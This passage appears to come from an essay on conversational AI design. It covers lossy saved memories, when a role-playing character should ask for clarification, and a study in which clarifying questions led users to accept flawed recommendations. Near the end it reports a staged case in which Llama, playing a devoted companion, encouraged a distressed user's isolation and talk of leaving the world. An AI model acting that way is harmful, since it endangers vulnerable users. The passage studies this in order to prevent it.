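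Saved memories also cause trouble, because they carry only part of an earlier conversation into the next one. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) separates facts about a user from what the user and the system agreed on. A summary might keep the fact that someone likes Italian food but lose the agreement to avoid a certain restaurant. The system could then recommend that restaurant because it suits the user's tastes.

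### Staying in role, asking or stepping out

When a remark doesn't fit the background, a designer can have the character carry on, ask what the speaker means, or drop the role. Asking is worthwhile if

chance of being wrong × cost of being wrong > cost of asking.

After hearing that the pitch was terrible, the groundskeeper had about an 11% chance of being wrong to take "pitch" to mean the grass. If he would spend an hour inspecting the field, acting on that guess wastes nearly seven minutes on average, while asking takes a few seconds, so asking is worthwhile. If he only means to say "Sorry to hear that," he doesn't need to ask.

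Asking also has a less obvious drawback. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the three answers each person received broke a stated requirement, for instance by recommending a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week.

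People who had answered questions were more satisfied than the others, but they spent less time reviewing each answer (55 seconds, against 81) and accepted more of the faulty answers unchanged (52%, against 39%). They accepted 60% of faulty answers when the fault was in a part they had been asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. Some of the difference between the groups is reasonable, because the answers these people received fitted their preferences better. But being asked about installation seems to have reassured people that the assistant had got the installation right.

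A character can sometimes ask for clarification without leaving the role. If a visitor says "our computer died this morning", the clerk could reply, "Good heavens, which of them?" This shows the visitor that he took "computer" to mean a person. He can't ask whether the visitor means a laptop, though, so a visitor who wants help with one has to notice the misunderstanding and explain.

Stepping out of role spoils a game and can ruin a simulation, since a trainee can't practise interviewing a patient who turns into an assistant halfway through. But staying in role can be far worse. Lu and colleagues staged another conversation in which a simulated user grew attached to Llama, stopped wanting to talk to anyone else and spoke of leaving the world behind. Llama, by then playing a devoted companion, encouraged this. With activation capping, it identified the user's distress and suggested contact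 with other people.

A designer can limit the damage to the fiction by having something other than the character help a visitor in difficulty. The clerk could pass the visitor to an ordinary assistant, clearly labelled as one, much as Weizenbaum's specialist script could hand a patient back to the interviewer.
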